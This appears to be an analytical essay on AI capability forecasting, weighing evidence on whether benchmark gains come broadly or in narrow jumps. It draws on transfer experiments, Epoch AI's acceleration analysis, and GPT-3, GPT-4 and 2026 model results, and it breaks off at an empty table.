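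The worlds differ only in what would happen if the developer spent its budget differently. If it spent all $60 million of the third model's budget on coding, it would get six units of coding skill and no mathematics in the contingent world, while in the deep world mathematics would improve along with coding.

Psychologists have had the same dispute about human intelligence. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that summarises test scores from one that causes them, and points to theories in which the factor summarises scores without causing them. In Godfrey Thomson's 1916 sampling theory, each test draws on many small abilities, and tests correlate because they share some of them. If there are 100 independent abilities of equal importance and each test uses a random 60, two tests share about 36, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. A large first factor appears even though no ability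 affects every test. In another theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate but help one another develop.

### What each world implies for a broad jump

In the deep world, a single technical advance is enough to cause a broad jump. If an advance that raises general ability past the threshold has a 5% chance of happening each year, and ten domains all depend heavily on that ability, the yearly chance of a broad jump is also about 5%. A narrow jump would be unusual and would need a special explanation, such as a flaw in one test.

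In the contingent world, a targeted advance normally produces a narrow jump. If ten domains each had an independent 5% chance of a jump per year, five or more would jump in the same year about once in 15,700 years. A broad jump therefore needs a cause that reaches many domains at once, either a sudden rise in resources or a training recipe that developers can reuse. If such a recipe has a 2% chance of arriving in a given year, the chance of a broad jump is at least 2%, roughly 300 times the figure for independent advances. Broad jumps can therefore be frequent in the contingent world too, but they depend on what developers can buy or reuse.

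A reusable recipe helps only where developers have suitable training tasks, so domains they neglect would stay near trend. The recipe may also spread too slowly to cause jumps across domains in the same year. OpenAI trained its first reasoning model on mathematics and coding problems, and developers have since extended the method to other kinds of work.

Larger training runs make it harder to tell shared ability from shared effort. If the dominant factor mostly tracks model size, as Kearns argues, one purchase of compute may improve many skills even if they have little else in common. In the contingent world, Burnham expects broad improvement to last only as long as growth and investment let developers keep paying for it, so a funding crisis could push most metrics below trend together.

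### The "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI also found a smaller component in its benchmark data, uncorrelated with the large first one. Its largest positive weights are on tests of agentic work, including The Agent Company (office tasks in a simulated firm), two tests of using a computer desktop, and a test of building factories in the video game Factorio. Its largest negative weights are on VideoMME (questions about videos), VPCT (predicting the motion of objects in pictures) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that score highest on this component, which Burnham calls "Claudiness", are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

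In Burnham's interpretation, Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics because Anthropic had not invested in it separately. This would be mild evidence for the contingent world. However, the component is only slightly larger than those in random data, so Burnham calls it borderline significant.

The evidence about mathematics is weaker than the evidence about vision. In PCA, the squares of a component's weights add up to 1, so each square is a benchmark's share of the component. The four agentic tests make up 54% of this component, the two vision tests 20% and FrontierMath only 7%. GPT-4o-mini is among the five lowest models and is not good at advanced mathematics, so its position probably reflects weak agentic results or relatively good vision.

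Noise is unlikely to put five models from one company at the top and five from another at the bottom. But models from the same company share data and methods, so these count as fewer than ten independent observations. Epoch AI's way of filling gaps in the table may also have made each company's models look more alike. The component is reasonable evidence that companies' priorities affect scores, but we can't use it to tell how much an advance in one domain would help another.

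### Training on one domain and testing on others

Experiments can measure that directly. Most use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes its successful approaches more likely. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked answers.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other domains. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. RL raised its average on four mathematics tests from 28% to 54%. Its average on four other reasoning tests rose from 30% to 51%, but about two thirds of that gain came from ACPBench, a planning test.

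The ACPBench score went from 11% to 65%, and the SFT versions reached 69%, so the model may mainly have learned how to answer that kind of question. The average gain on the other reasoning tests was 9.5 points, compared with 26 in mathematics. The paper's transferability index, which divides the average relative gain in other domains by that in mathematics, is about 80% with ACPBench and 15% without it.

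The training method mattered as much as the subject. One SFT version trained on the same problems reached 50% in mathematics, but its coding score fell from 30% to 22% and its instruction-following score from 69% to 42%. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that RL on mathematics preserved other skills better than SFT did, although the gains outside mathematics were limited.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of RL on the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base. One version was trained on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, with a program marking each answer right or wrong. Another was trained on 5,000 chat requests, with answers scored by a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. The mathematics version improved at programming as much as the chat version, although its training problems contained almost no programming.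 Its gain at conversation was 45% of the chat version's on one test and 71% on another.

This is the clearest case of partial transfer, but it may not involve much new ability. Training on only 1,000 requests produced most of the gains in mathematics and coding, which suggests that RL drew out abilities the model already had from pretraining. Better formatting explains little of the gain, since reasoning errors on one mathematics test fell from 27% to 20% while formatting errors fell from 1.8% to 0.6%. The chat requests also covered many subjects, and the reward model may score correct reasoning higher, which makes the transfer from chat to mathematics less surprising.

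*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on one kind of task that takes dozens of steps made it worse at other kinds. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on one of four simulated environments at a time and tested it on the other three. The environments were household chores, online shopping, laboratory experiments and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Scores rose by 20 to 61 points in the training environment, but all twelve scores in the other environments fell, by an average of 4.4 points. Training on household chores nearly halved the score on laboratory experiments, even though both involve finding and handling objects in simulated rooms.

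| Study | Training | Gain in the trained domain | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | RL on mathematics | +26.2 (four tests) | Science +15.1, coding +10.9, medical questions +2.6 |
| Yin and colleagues | RL on mathematics | +8.2 (MATH500) | Coding +24.4, science 0, conversation +25.6 |
| Yin and colleagues | RL on chat | +56.9 (AlpacaEval 2) | Mathematics +7.6, coding +23.8, science +5.6 |
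| Liu and colleagues | RL on household chores | +60.6 | Shopping −7.8, laboratory −8.0, Sokoban −4.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | RL on Sokoban | +35.7 | Shopping −4.3, household −1.9, laboratory −5.0 |

*Changes are in percentage points.*

The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. The Qwen models were base models with little or no practice at following instructions, so almost any RL would teach them to work through a question and give a clear answer, which helps on every test. Like frontier models, the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, so the losses that Liu and colleagues found may be a better guide to what further narrow training would do. But frontier models are far larger, and developers train them on many domains at once, which may prevent such losses. Liu and colleagues reduced most of the losses by adding irrelevant text to the training environments,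 but eight of the nine scores they reported for that Llama version still stayed below their starting values.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared models trained on mathematics, coding, database queries or general questions, using statistical bounds on performance instead of plain scores. Nine of the twelve cross-domain combinations improved on the original model. Training on mathematics helped in all three other domains, but mathematics was the hardest domain to improve by training on something else. *When Domains Interact* (2026) similarly found that training in other domains interfered more with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles. A jump that begins in mathematics may therefore spread further than one that begins elsewhere.

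Partial transfer can produce a broad jump, but only if the gain in the first domain is large. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the other reasoning tests, excluding ACPBench, gained about 36% as many points as mathematics. If that ratio held for surprises, and every domain had the same threshold in points, a surprise in mathematics would have to be almost three times the threshold to push the other domains over it.

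### What developers pay for

Developers buy a great many RL training tasks for specific jobs, which they would have little reason to do if RL on a few subjects improved everything. An RL environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks and usually an automatic way to mark them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several of them put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, developers buy huge numbers of environments because each one often improves performance in only one domain.

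Suppliers' revenue suggests the same conclusion. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report that Mercor, which provides training data and evaluations written by human experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of it came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims in *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026) that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Full transfer should eventually reduce that demand, but Foody has an obvious interest in saying it will grow.

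Defenders of the deep view can reply that this spending is small compared with spending on compute, which can improve many abilities at once. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's research compute for 2026 at about $19 billion. Developers may get most of their progress from general ability and buy specialised tasks to make a product reliable. Burnham himself accepts that developers could be buying all this data even if RL transfers very well between domains.

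The prices also suggest how easily developers could suddenly increase their effort. A thousand tasks in each of 100 domains, at $2,000 a task, would cost $200 million. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers use about $2,400 of compute per task, which would add $240 million. A leading developer could afford both, but Barber and Denain's interviewees say that the main obstacle is producing more tasks without lowering their quality, so the supply of good tasks will probably grow steadily. A better training method is a more plausible cause of a sudden broad jump, because a developer could apply it to all its existing tasks within months.

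Such a jump could also involve several companies, because suppliers often sell the same environment to more than one developer. Exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much.

### Evidence for a shared ability, and positions in between

The best evidence for a shared ability comes from tasks that developers probably did not train for. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which is unlikely to have been part of their later training. On MirrorCode, where models must rebuild large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI considers it an open question whether RL has passed a threshold beyond which it improves everything at once.

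Supporters of the contingent view can answer that neither test is very far from the training data. The game puzzles resemble chess puzzles, and a rare programming language still uses the logic of programming. It is less clear how well models generalise to tasks that are hard to mark, such as judging whether a business plan is sensible.

A shared ability might also cover only some kinds of task. Epoch AI suggests that gains on the ECI may come largely from models reasoning coherently over longer stretches of text. If so, better coherence would improve long projects in law, science and software together but do little for short factual questions. A study described by Cambridge Judge Business School rates tasks on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. It found that models' strengths and weaknesses vary with their size, reasoning method and family. Changes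 in size or reasoning method may therefore affect many abilities, but not equally.

Partial and uneven transfer fits the evidence better than either extreme. Pretraining seems closer to the deep world, because one process improves many skills, while later training on specific tasks seems closer to the contingent one. A forecaster should therefore consider a broad jump more likely after an advance in pretraining, or in a training method that works across domains, than after an advance aimed at one kind of task.

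### An experiment that would separate them

Burnham proposes finding an unusual benchmark that models could not have trained on and checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. The choice is also biased, because tests on which leading models do badly attract more attention. A correlation would still leave the cause uncertain, because newer models have had both more compute and more specialised training.

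A developer could get a clearer answer by changing the training in only one domain. It would take two copies of a model that already follows instructions well and give one extra RL on mathematics and the other only practice in presenting answers. Both copies would then take new, private tests in distant domains, such as guiding a technician through a repair or interpreting a video. In the deep world, the copy with extra mathematics would do better on all of these tests, with larger gains on those with higher loadings. In the contingent world, it would do better only at mathematics and closely related work.

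If both copies score about 50% and their results are independent, each test would need about 1,250 questions for a four-percentage-point difference to be two standard deviations from zero. The developer would also have to repeat the experiment with SFT and with other training domains, because both affected transfer in the smaller studies.

Public releases are weak evidence of whether shared ability or shared effort makes metrics improve together. ChinaTalk attributes the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 entirely to later training on the same base model, which would rule out new pretraining as the cause. But developers usually train for many domains between releases, so a broad improvement could still come from either.

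## How broad the gains were from GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Both came before reasoning models, and today's frontier models far exceed them. But OpenAI tested each on dozens of tasks and published the results alongside those of weaker models, so we can compare how much different abilities improved at once.

### GPT-3, its smaller siblings and earlier records

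*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models of one design that OpenAI trained, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the largest, GPT-3, used roughly 13 times as much compute as the next largest, which had 13 billion parameters. For the scores in the table, both models had worked examples in the prompt, often 10 to 100, but unlike most of the earlier record holders, they had no further training on the task.

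| Task | Test | 13 billion | GPT-3 | Gain in log-odds | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a passage's last word | LAMBADA | 81.3% | 86.4% | +0.4 | 68.0% |
| Choosing an ending | HellaSwag | 71.3% | 79.3% | +0.4 | 85.6% |
| Answering trivia | TriviaQA | 57.5% | 71.2% | +0.6 | 68.0% |
| Answering search queries | Natural Questions | 21.0% | 29.9% | +0.5 | 44.5% |
| Resolving pronouns | WinoGrande | 70.0% | 77.7% | +0.4 | 84.6% |
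| School science | ARC Challenge | 44.8% | 51.5% | +0.3 | 78.5% |
| Adversarial inference | ANLI, round 3 | 34.5% | 40.2% | +0.2 | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic | Three-digit addition | 8% | 80% | +3.8 | – |

GPT-3 can look like a broad advance or a narrow one, depending on the baseline. It was moderately better than the smaller model at nearly everything and far better at arithmetic, but it beat the earlier record on only two of the seven tests that had one. It was far behind the record in reading comprehension, scoring 36.5 on DROP, a test that requires some arithmetic, where the record was 89.1.

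The largest lead over an earlier record, 18 points on LAMBADA, came partly from posing the question differently. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 76.2%, 8 points above the record. Examples added another 10 points by showing the model that the answer was always a single word. With them, even a 2.7-billion-parameter version scored 78.1%, well above the record set by a 17-billion-parameter model.

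GPT-3 was weakest at comparing two sentences. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in both, it scored 49.4%, about what guessing would give, although Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question. ANLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. All the smaller models scored close to the 33% expected from chance. Correcting for lucky guesses would raise the ANLI gain in the table from 0.2 to about 1.8, but the corrected figure is very rough because the smaller model's score was only one standard deviation above chance.

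### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

These gains did not require a sudden change in the models' ability to predict text. In earlier research, language models' loss, or log-perplexity, had followed a power law, falling by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. Brown and colleagues extended that curve to 100 times more compute and found at most a slight departure from it.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues point out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that individual abilities can still appear abruptly. A single task is a tiny part of what a model can do, so performance on it can change quickly while the average across tasks barely moves. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the largest got 80%. In another,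 a Google model's success rate on programming problems barely improved as its size grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% when its size doubled.

The third example is less convincing. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and the full version, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%. The full version is more than 40 times as large, so we can't tell from these scores alone whether the rise in between was sudden.

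Some of the abruptness comes from the way researchers mark answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that sharp jumps appear on all-or-nothing measures such as exact match, while the probability a model assigns to each correct token improves smoothly. In three-digit addition, for example, a model that gets each of three digits right with probability q, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability q³. Whole-answer scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to per-digit accuracy of 22%, 43% and 93%. The per-digit rise begins earlier and looks less sudden, though the last step is still large.

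*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) examined six tasks on which accuracy stayed at chance until models reached a certain size. On a finer measure, performance improved with size even among the small models. This supports Schaeffer's argument, but other results suggest that some thresholds are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answers on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Even this smooth measure began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

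It is still hard to predict where such thresholds lie. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. Scores on the rest were noisy, showed no trend, fell, changed direction or improved suddenly. The pattern also depended on the experimental set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another.

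The abilities may still have a common cause. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models which predict text equally well have the same abilities, even when those abilities are hard to forecast. Lourie and colleagues found a looser link, because changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data seemed better. Pretraining loss therefore seems to be a strong common driver of the abilities, but not the only one.

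### Why scattered jumps need no jump in the driver

Suppose 24 tasks depend on one driver that improves steadily, and each task's score jumps from near zero to near 100% when the driver reaches that task's threshold. If the thresholds are one month of progress apart, one task jumps every month for two years. Every jump is narrow, and the driver stays on trend. A forecaster who saw all these jumps might wrongly conclude that the tasks were unrelated.

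If the driver then made six months of progress in one month, six tasks would jump together. Past narrow jumps wouldn't have helped predict this, because they depended on where the thresholds were, not on how often the driver departed from its expected pace. To estimate the chance of a broad jump, a forecaster therefore needs to know how much the driver's pace varies.

Several tasks can also jump together while the driver stays on trend, if their thresholds are close. In GPT-3's arithmetic tests, for example, the 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, and every other kind of problem right less than 10% of the time. The full-size GPT-3 scored 99% to 100% on two-digit addition and subtraction and 80% to 94% on the three-digit versions. These four scores rose sharply, but they measure much the same skill, so together they count as a narrow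 jump.

Infrequent releases also bunch jumps together. If the developer in the example released a model every six months instead of every month, each release would pass six thresholds at once. The number of tasks that jump from one release to the next therefore depends partly on how long the developer waited.

### GPT-4 by subject

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 34 exams and programming tests. OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size or training compute, so outsiders can't work out how much of the improvement came from scale. The table lists percentiles among human test-takers for some of the exams.

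| Subject | Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | LSAT | 40th | 88th |
| Biology | US olympiad semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| Chemistry | AP Chemistry | 22nd–46th | 71st–88th |
| Economics | AP Macroeconomics | 33rd–48th | 84th–100th |
| Mathematics | GRE Quantitative | 25th | 80th |
| Mathematics | AP Calculus BC | 0th–7th | 43rd–59th |
| Mathematics | AMC 10 | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
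| Writing | GRE Writing | 54th | 54th |
| Literature | AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Programming | Codeforces contests | Below 5th | Below 5th |

GPT-4 scored higher on 26 of the 34 tests, the same on seven and lower on one. Three of the seven unchanged scores, in art history, environmental science and psychology, were already at the top grade. The other four were in world history, GRE Writing and both AP English exams. AP grades run only from 1 to 5, so GPT-4's English may have improved without reaching the next grade.

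The only drop, on the AMC 10 mathematics contest, is probably noise. GPT-3.5 scored 36 out of 150 and GPT-4 scored 30, a difference equivalent to one correct answer. Random guessing would also earn 30 on average. On the harder AMC 12, the score doubled from 30 for GPT-3.5 to 60 for GPT-4.

Programming scores fit the idea that a common driver improves different tasks as it passes different thresholds. On LeetCode, a site for practising coding problems, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, up from 12, and 21 of 80 medium ones, up from 8. It solved 3 of 45 hard problems, up from none, so a forecaster who tracked only the hard set would have seen almost no change.

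On standard benchmarks, the breadth of GPT-4's gains again depends on the baseline. The next table gives these gains in log-odds over GPT-3.5 and over the best earlier result from any system.

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | Best earlier result | GPT-4 | Gain over GPT-3.5 | Gain over the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 85.2% | 86.5% | 96.3% | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 85.5% | 85.6% | 95.3% | +1.2 | +1.2 |
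| MMLU | 70.0% | 75.2% | 86.4% | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 57.1% | 87.3% | 92.0% | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| WinoGrande | 81.6% | 85.1% | 87.5% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 48.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| DROP | 64.1 | 88.4 | 80.9 | +0.9 | −0.6 |

The gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 were broad. All seven scores rose, by an average of about 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The frontier score barely moved on HumanEval and didn't move at all on DROP, because other systems had already done as well or better. OpenAI included part of GSM-8K's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, so the GSM-8K score is weaker evidence of improvement than the others.

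### The bar exam

GPT-4's best-known result was its score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which aspiring lawyers take in many US states. OpenAI reported 298 points out of 400, around the 90th percentile, compared with 213 points and the 10th percentile for GPT-3.5. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, notes that the percentile rose more on this exam than on any other.

GPT-4's 90th-percentile result on the bar exam appears to come from a comparison with people who took it in Illinois in February, most of whom had failed it before. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile of July takers and the 62nd of first-time takers. Among those who passed, it was slightly below the median overall and at only the 15th percentile on the essays. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion.

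The correction lowers GPT-4's rank more than it lowers the gain from GPT-3.5. Among first-time takers, GPT-3.5 falls to the 2nd percentile, so the gain is still 60 percentile points, compared with the 80 that OpenAI reported.

Percentiles also exaggerate gains in the middle of the range, where most people's scores are. By Martínez's estimates, going from 280 to 300 points moves a first-time taker up 23 percentiles, while going from 340 to 360 adds only five. Scores on the multiple-choice half of the exam can be compared without percentiles. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported a score of 50.3% for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 later scored 75.7%, a result that Martínez reproduced almost exactly. The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 1.1 in log-odds, the same as GPT-4's average gain on the seven benchmarks.

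The essay scores are less reliable. The graders used sample answers instead of the official marking guide, had no reported training as bar examiners, and did not at first mark the essays blind. GPT-4's apparent improvement on legal essays is therefore weak evidence that its writing got better, and its results on the other writing exams were flat.

### Gains and surprises

A large gain over an earlier model may not be surprising. ARC Challenge scores rose by 45 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but those models were almost three years apart, and GPT-3.5 had already gained 34 of those points. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year over that period, a forecaster should have expected compute to rise about 90-fold.

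Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted success rates on HumanEval, after leaving out the 15 hardest problems and sorting the rest into six groups by difficulty. These forecasts were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI therefore expected much of GPT-4's gain in coding, although outsiders had no such forecast. GPT-4 did break one trend, on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where earlier models had become worse as they grew.

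Progress can match the trend in compute and still come earlier than expected, as it did with GPT-3. The model's loss was about right for its size and compute, but its size was five or six months ahead of trend. The largest language models had grown from roughly 100 million parameters in mid-2018 to 17 billion in February 2020. At that pace, another tenfold increase would have taken about nine months, but GPT-3 arrived less than four months later.

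The same calculation for GPT-4 on MMLU puts it about six months ahead of trend, though a trend based on two records is very uncertain. Gopher set a record of 60% in December 2021, and Google's Flan-PaLM raised it to 75.2% in October 2022, a gain of 0.70 in log-odds in ten months. GPT-4 added 0.74 in the next five months, a gain that would have taken 11 months at the earlier pace. The HumanEval record rose by only about one point, so there is no sign of a positive surprise in coding.

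The bar exam had no comparable series of earlier scores, but three months before GPT-4's release, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* predicted that a language model would soon pass the multiple-choice section. Most of the other exams had neither an earlier series nor a published forecast. Their results are good evidence that GPT-4 was broadly better than GPT-3.5, but we can't tell how many of the 26 gains were jumps.

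## How broad gains have been since reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, in September 2024, and the full o1 followed in December. In OpenAI's comparisons with GPT-4o, the gains were large in competition mathematics, competitive programming and hard science questions. People who compared answers to writing tasks showed little preference for the new models.

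### The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1

In one edition of the ECI, Epoch AI puts o1-preview at 135.8 (90% interval 132.2 to 139.3) and o1 at 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7). It fixes the best model before them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024, at 130.

Models without the reasoning technique gained 6 points a year in that edition. At that rate, the best score should have risen by 3 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but it rose by 12.7. The extra 9.7 points equal about 19 months of progress, or 16 months using the low end of o1's interval. Reasoning models have since gained 14 points a year. At that faster rate, o1 was only about five months ahead, but nobody could have known the rate in 2024.

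GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, doesn't use the reasoning technique. It scored 137.6, and the top of its interval, 139.4, is below the bottom of o1's. The technique therefore probably caused most of the step.

A single index can't show how broad the step was, and the ECI leaves out some of the tests on which o1 gained least. The index needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI excludes benchmarks that produce Elo ratings, which rank models by head-to-head comparisons. Tests of which model's writing people prefer usually use Elo ratings.

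### Epoch AI's test of four metrics

Epoch AI dates the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. If that date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. But the date may be wrong, because a few record-setting models determine when the acceleration appears to start. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster later, in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the acceleration more thoroughly, on four metrics.

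| Metric | Source of the scores | Data used for the first forecast end in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, with models from March 2022 | June 2024 | Accelerated |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Accelerated |
| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, mock AIME contests and MathArena | September 2024 | Accelerated |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | No acceleration |

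Epoch AI built the last two indices with the same kind of item response model that underlies the ECI. For WeirdML V2, it first corrected the scores for lucky guesses and for tasks where even the best possible answer scores below 100%.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. One was a straight line, another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five curved upwards at increasing rates, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

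Epoch AI then compared the curves by how well they predicted results that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the later ones, added the next model to the data and repeated the process. It calculated errors for the next release and for the following three, six, nine and twelve months. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by the six-month errors, which prevented it from emphasising whichever period gave the most striking result.

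Epoch AI tested the ranking in two more ways. It ran the analysis on four selections of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster. The main conclusions held for all four. Epoch AI also dropped one model or one block of days at a time to see which other curves could have ranked first.

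On the three metrics that accelerated, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher, which is a jump, and then improved two to three times as fast, which is a change of trend. Several of the upward curves predicted almost as well, so the test is stronger evidence of an acceleration than of any particular growth rate. Epoch AI also chose to separate the two groups in 2026, already knowing that reasoning models had done well, and a forecaster in 2024 might not have made the same split.

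The label "reasoning" covers several changes. Within the same few months, developers began using more compute to answer each question, relied more heavily on RL, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI doesn't try to separate the effects of these changes.

A single straight line predicted WeirdML V2 scores best. Epoch AI attributes this to the benchmark's setting, which developers have not targeted with RL: models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. With five scores spread evenly over a year, each with a standard error of 3 points, the estimated slope would have a standard error of 3.8 points a year. A rise from 6 to 14 points a year would then be only about two standard errors, even if the later slope were known exactly. The result is therefore weak evidence that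 progress on WeirdML did not speed up.

Three of the four metrics accelerated, but Epoch AI warns that these three lie mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. They also overlap, because the Epoch Capabilities Index includes Epoch AI's mathematics benchmarks, so the three represent perhaps two domains.

### Time horizons on tests and at work

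METR's time horizon is the most familiar sign of the acceleration. The article *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three months from o1 to Opus 4.6. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the doubling time since o1 could be anything from two months to almost five.

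The tasks are self-contained and easy to check, but Lee points out that much real work is neither. Horizons can be far shorter on such work, even within software and AI research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, examines records from inside two AI developers. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam's estimates from ECI scores and METR's benchmark are roughly six to nine hours, which is 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

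Part of this gap arises because METR defines a task's length as the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold. The long horizons are also extrapolated from ECI scores rather than measured directly.

Two measures can differ in level and still jump together. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that is right, gains on benchmarks did not bring equal gains in research work during those months. But the evidence covers one company over a few months, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

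### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's strongest claims for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, concern difficult problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (where models explore unfamiliar interactive environments), and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test).

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9% score came from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two scores are 6.4 apart in log-odds, almost three times the largest gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on the seven standard benchmarks. A forecaster therefore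 has to name both the benchmark and the harness in advance.

Astra's results on office work were more mixed. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra scored 69% on its version of AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 0.4 in log-odds. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Astra was about 90 Elo points ahead, which implies it would win about 63% of comparisons with Sol. Its analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was rated lower.

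### Claude Fable 5.2, test by test

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The table below takes the scores from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and converts the gains to log-odds. The column for the best other model uses the highest score among Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, where Anthropic gives one. The scores for the two cybersecurity tests and protein design are from Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards.

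| Work | Test | Fable 5.1 | Best other model | Fable 5.2 | Gain over Fable 5.1 | Gain over best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
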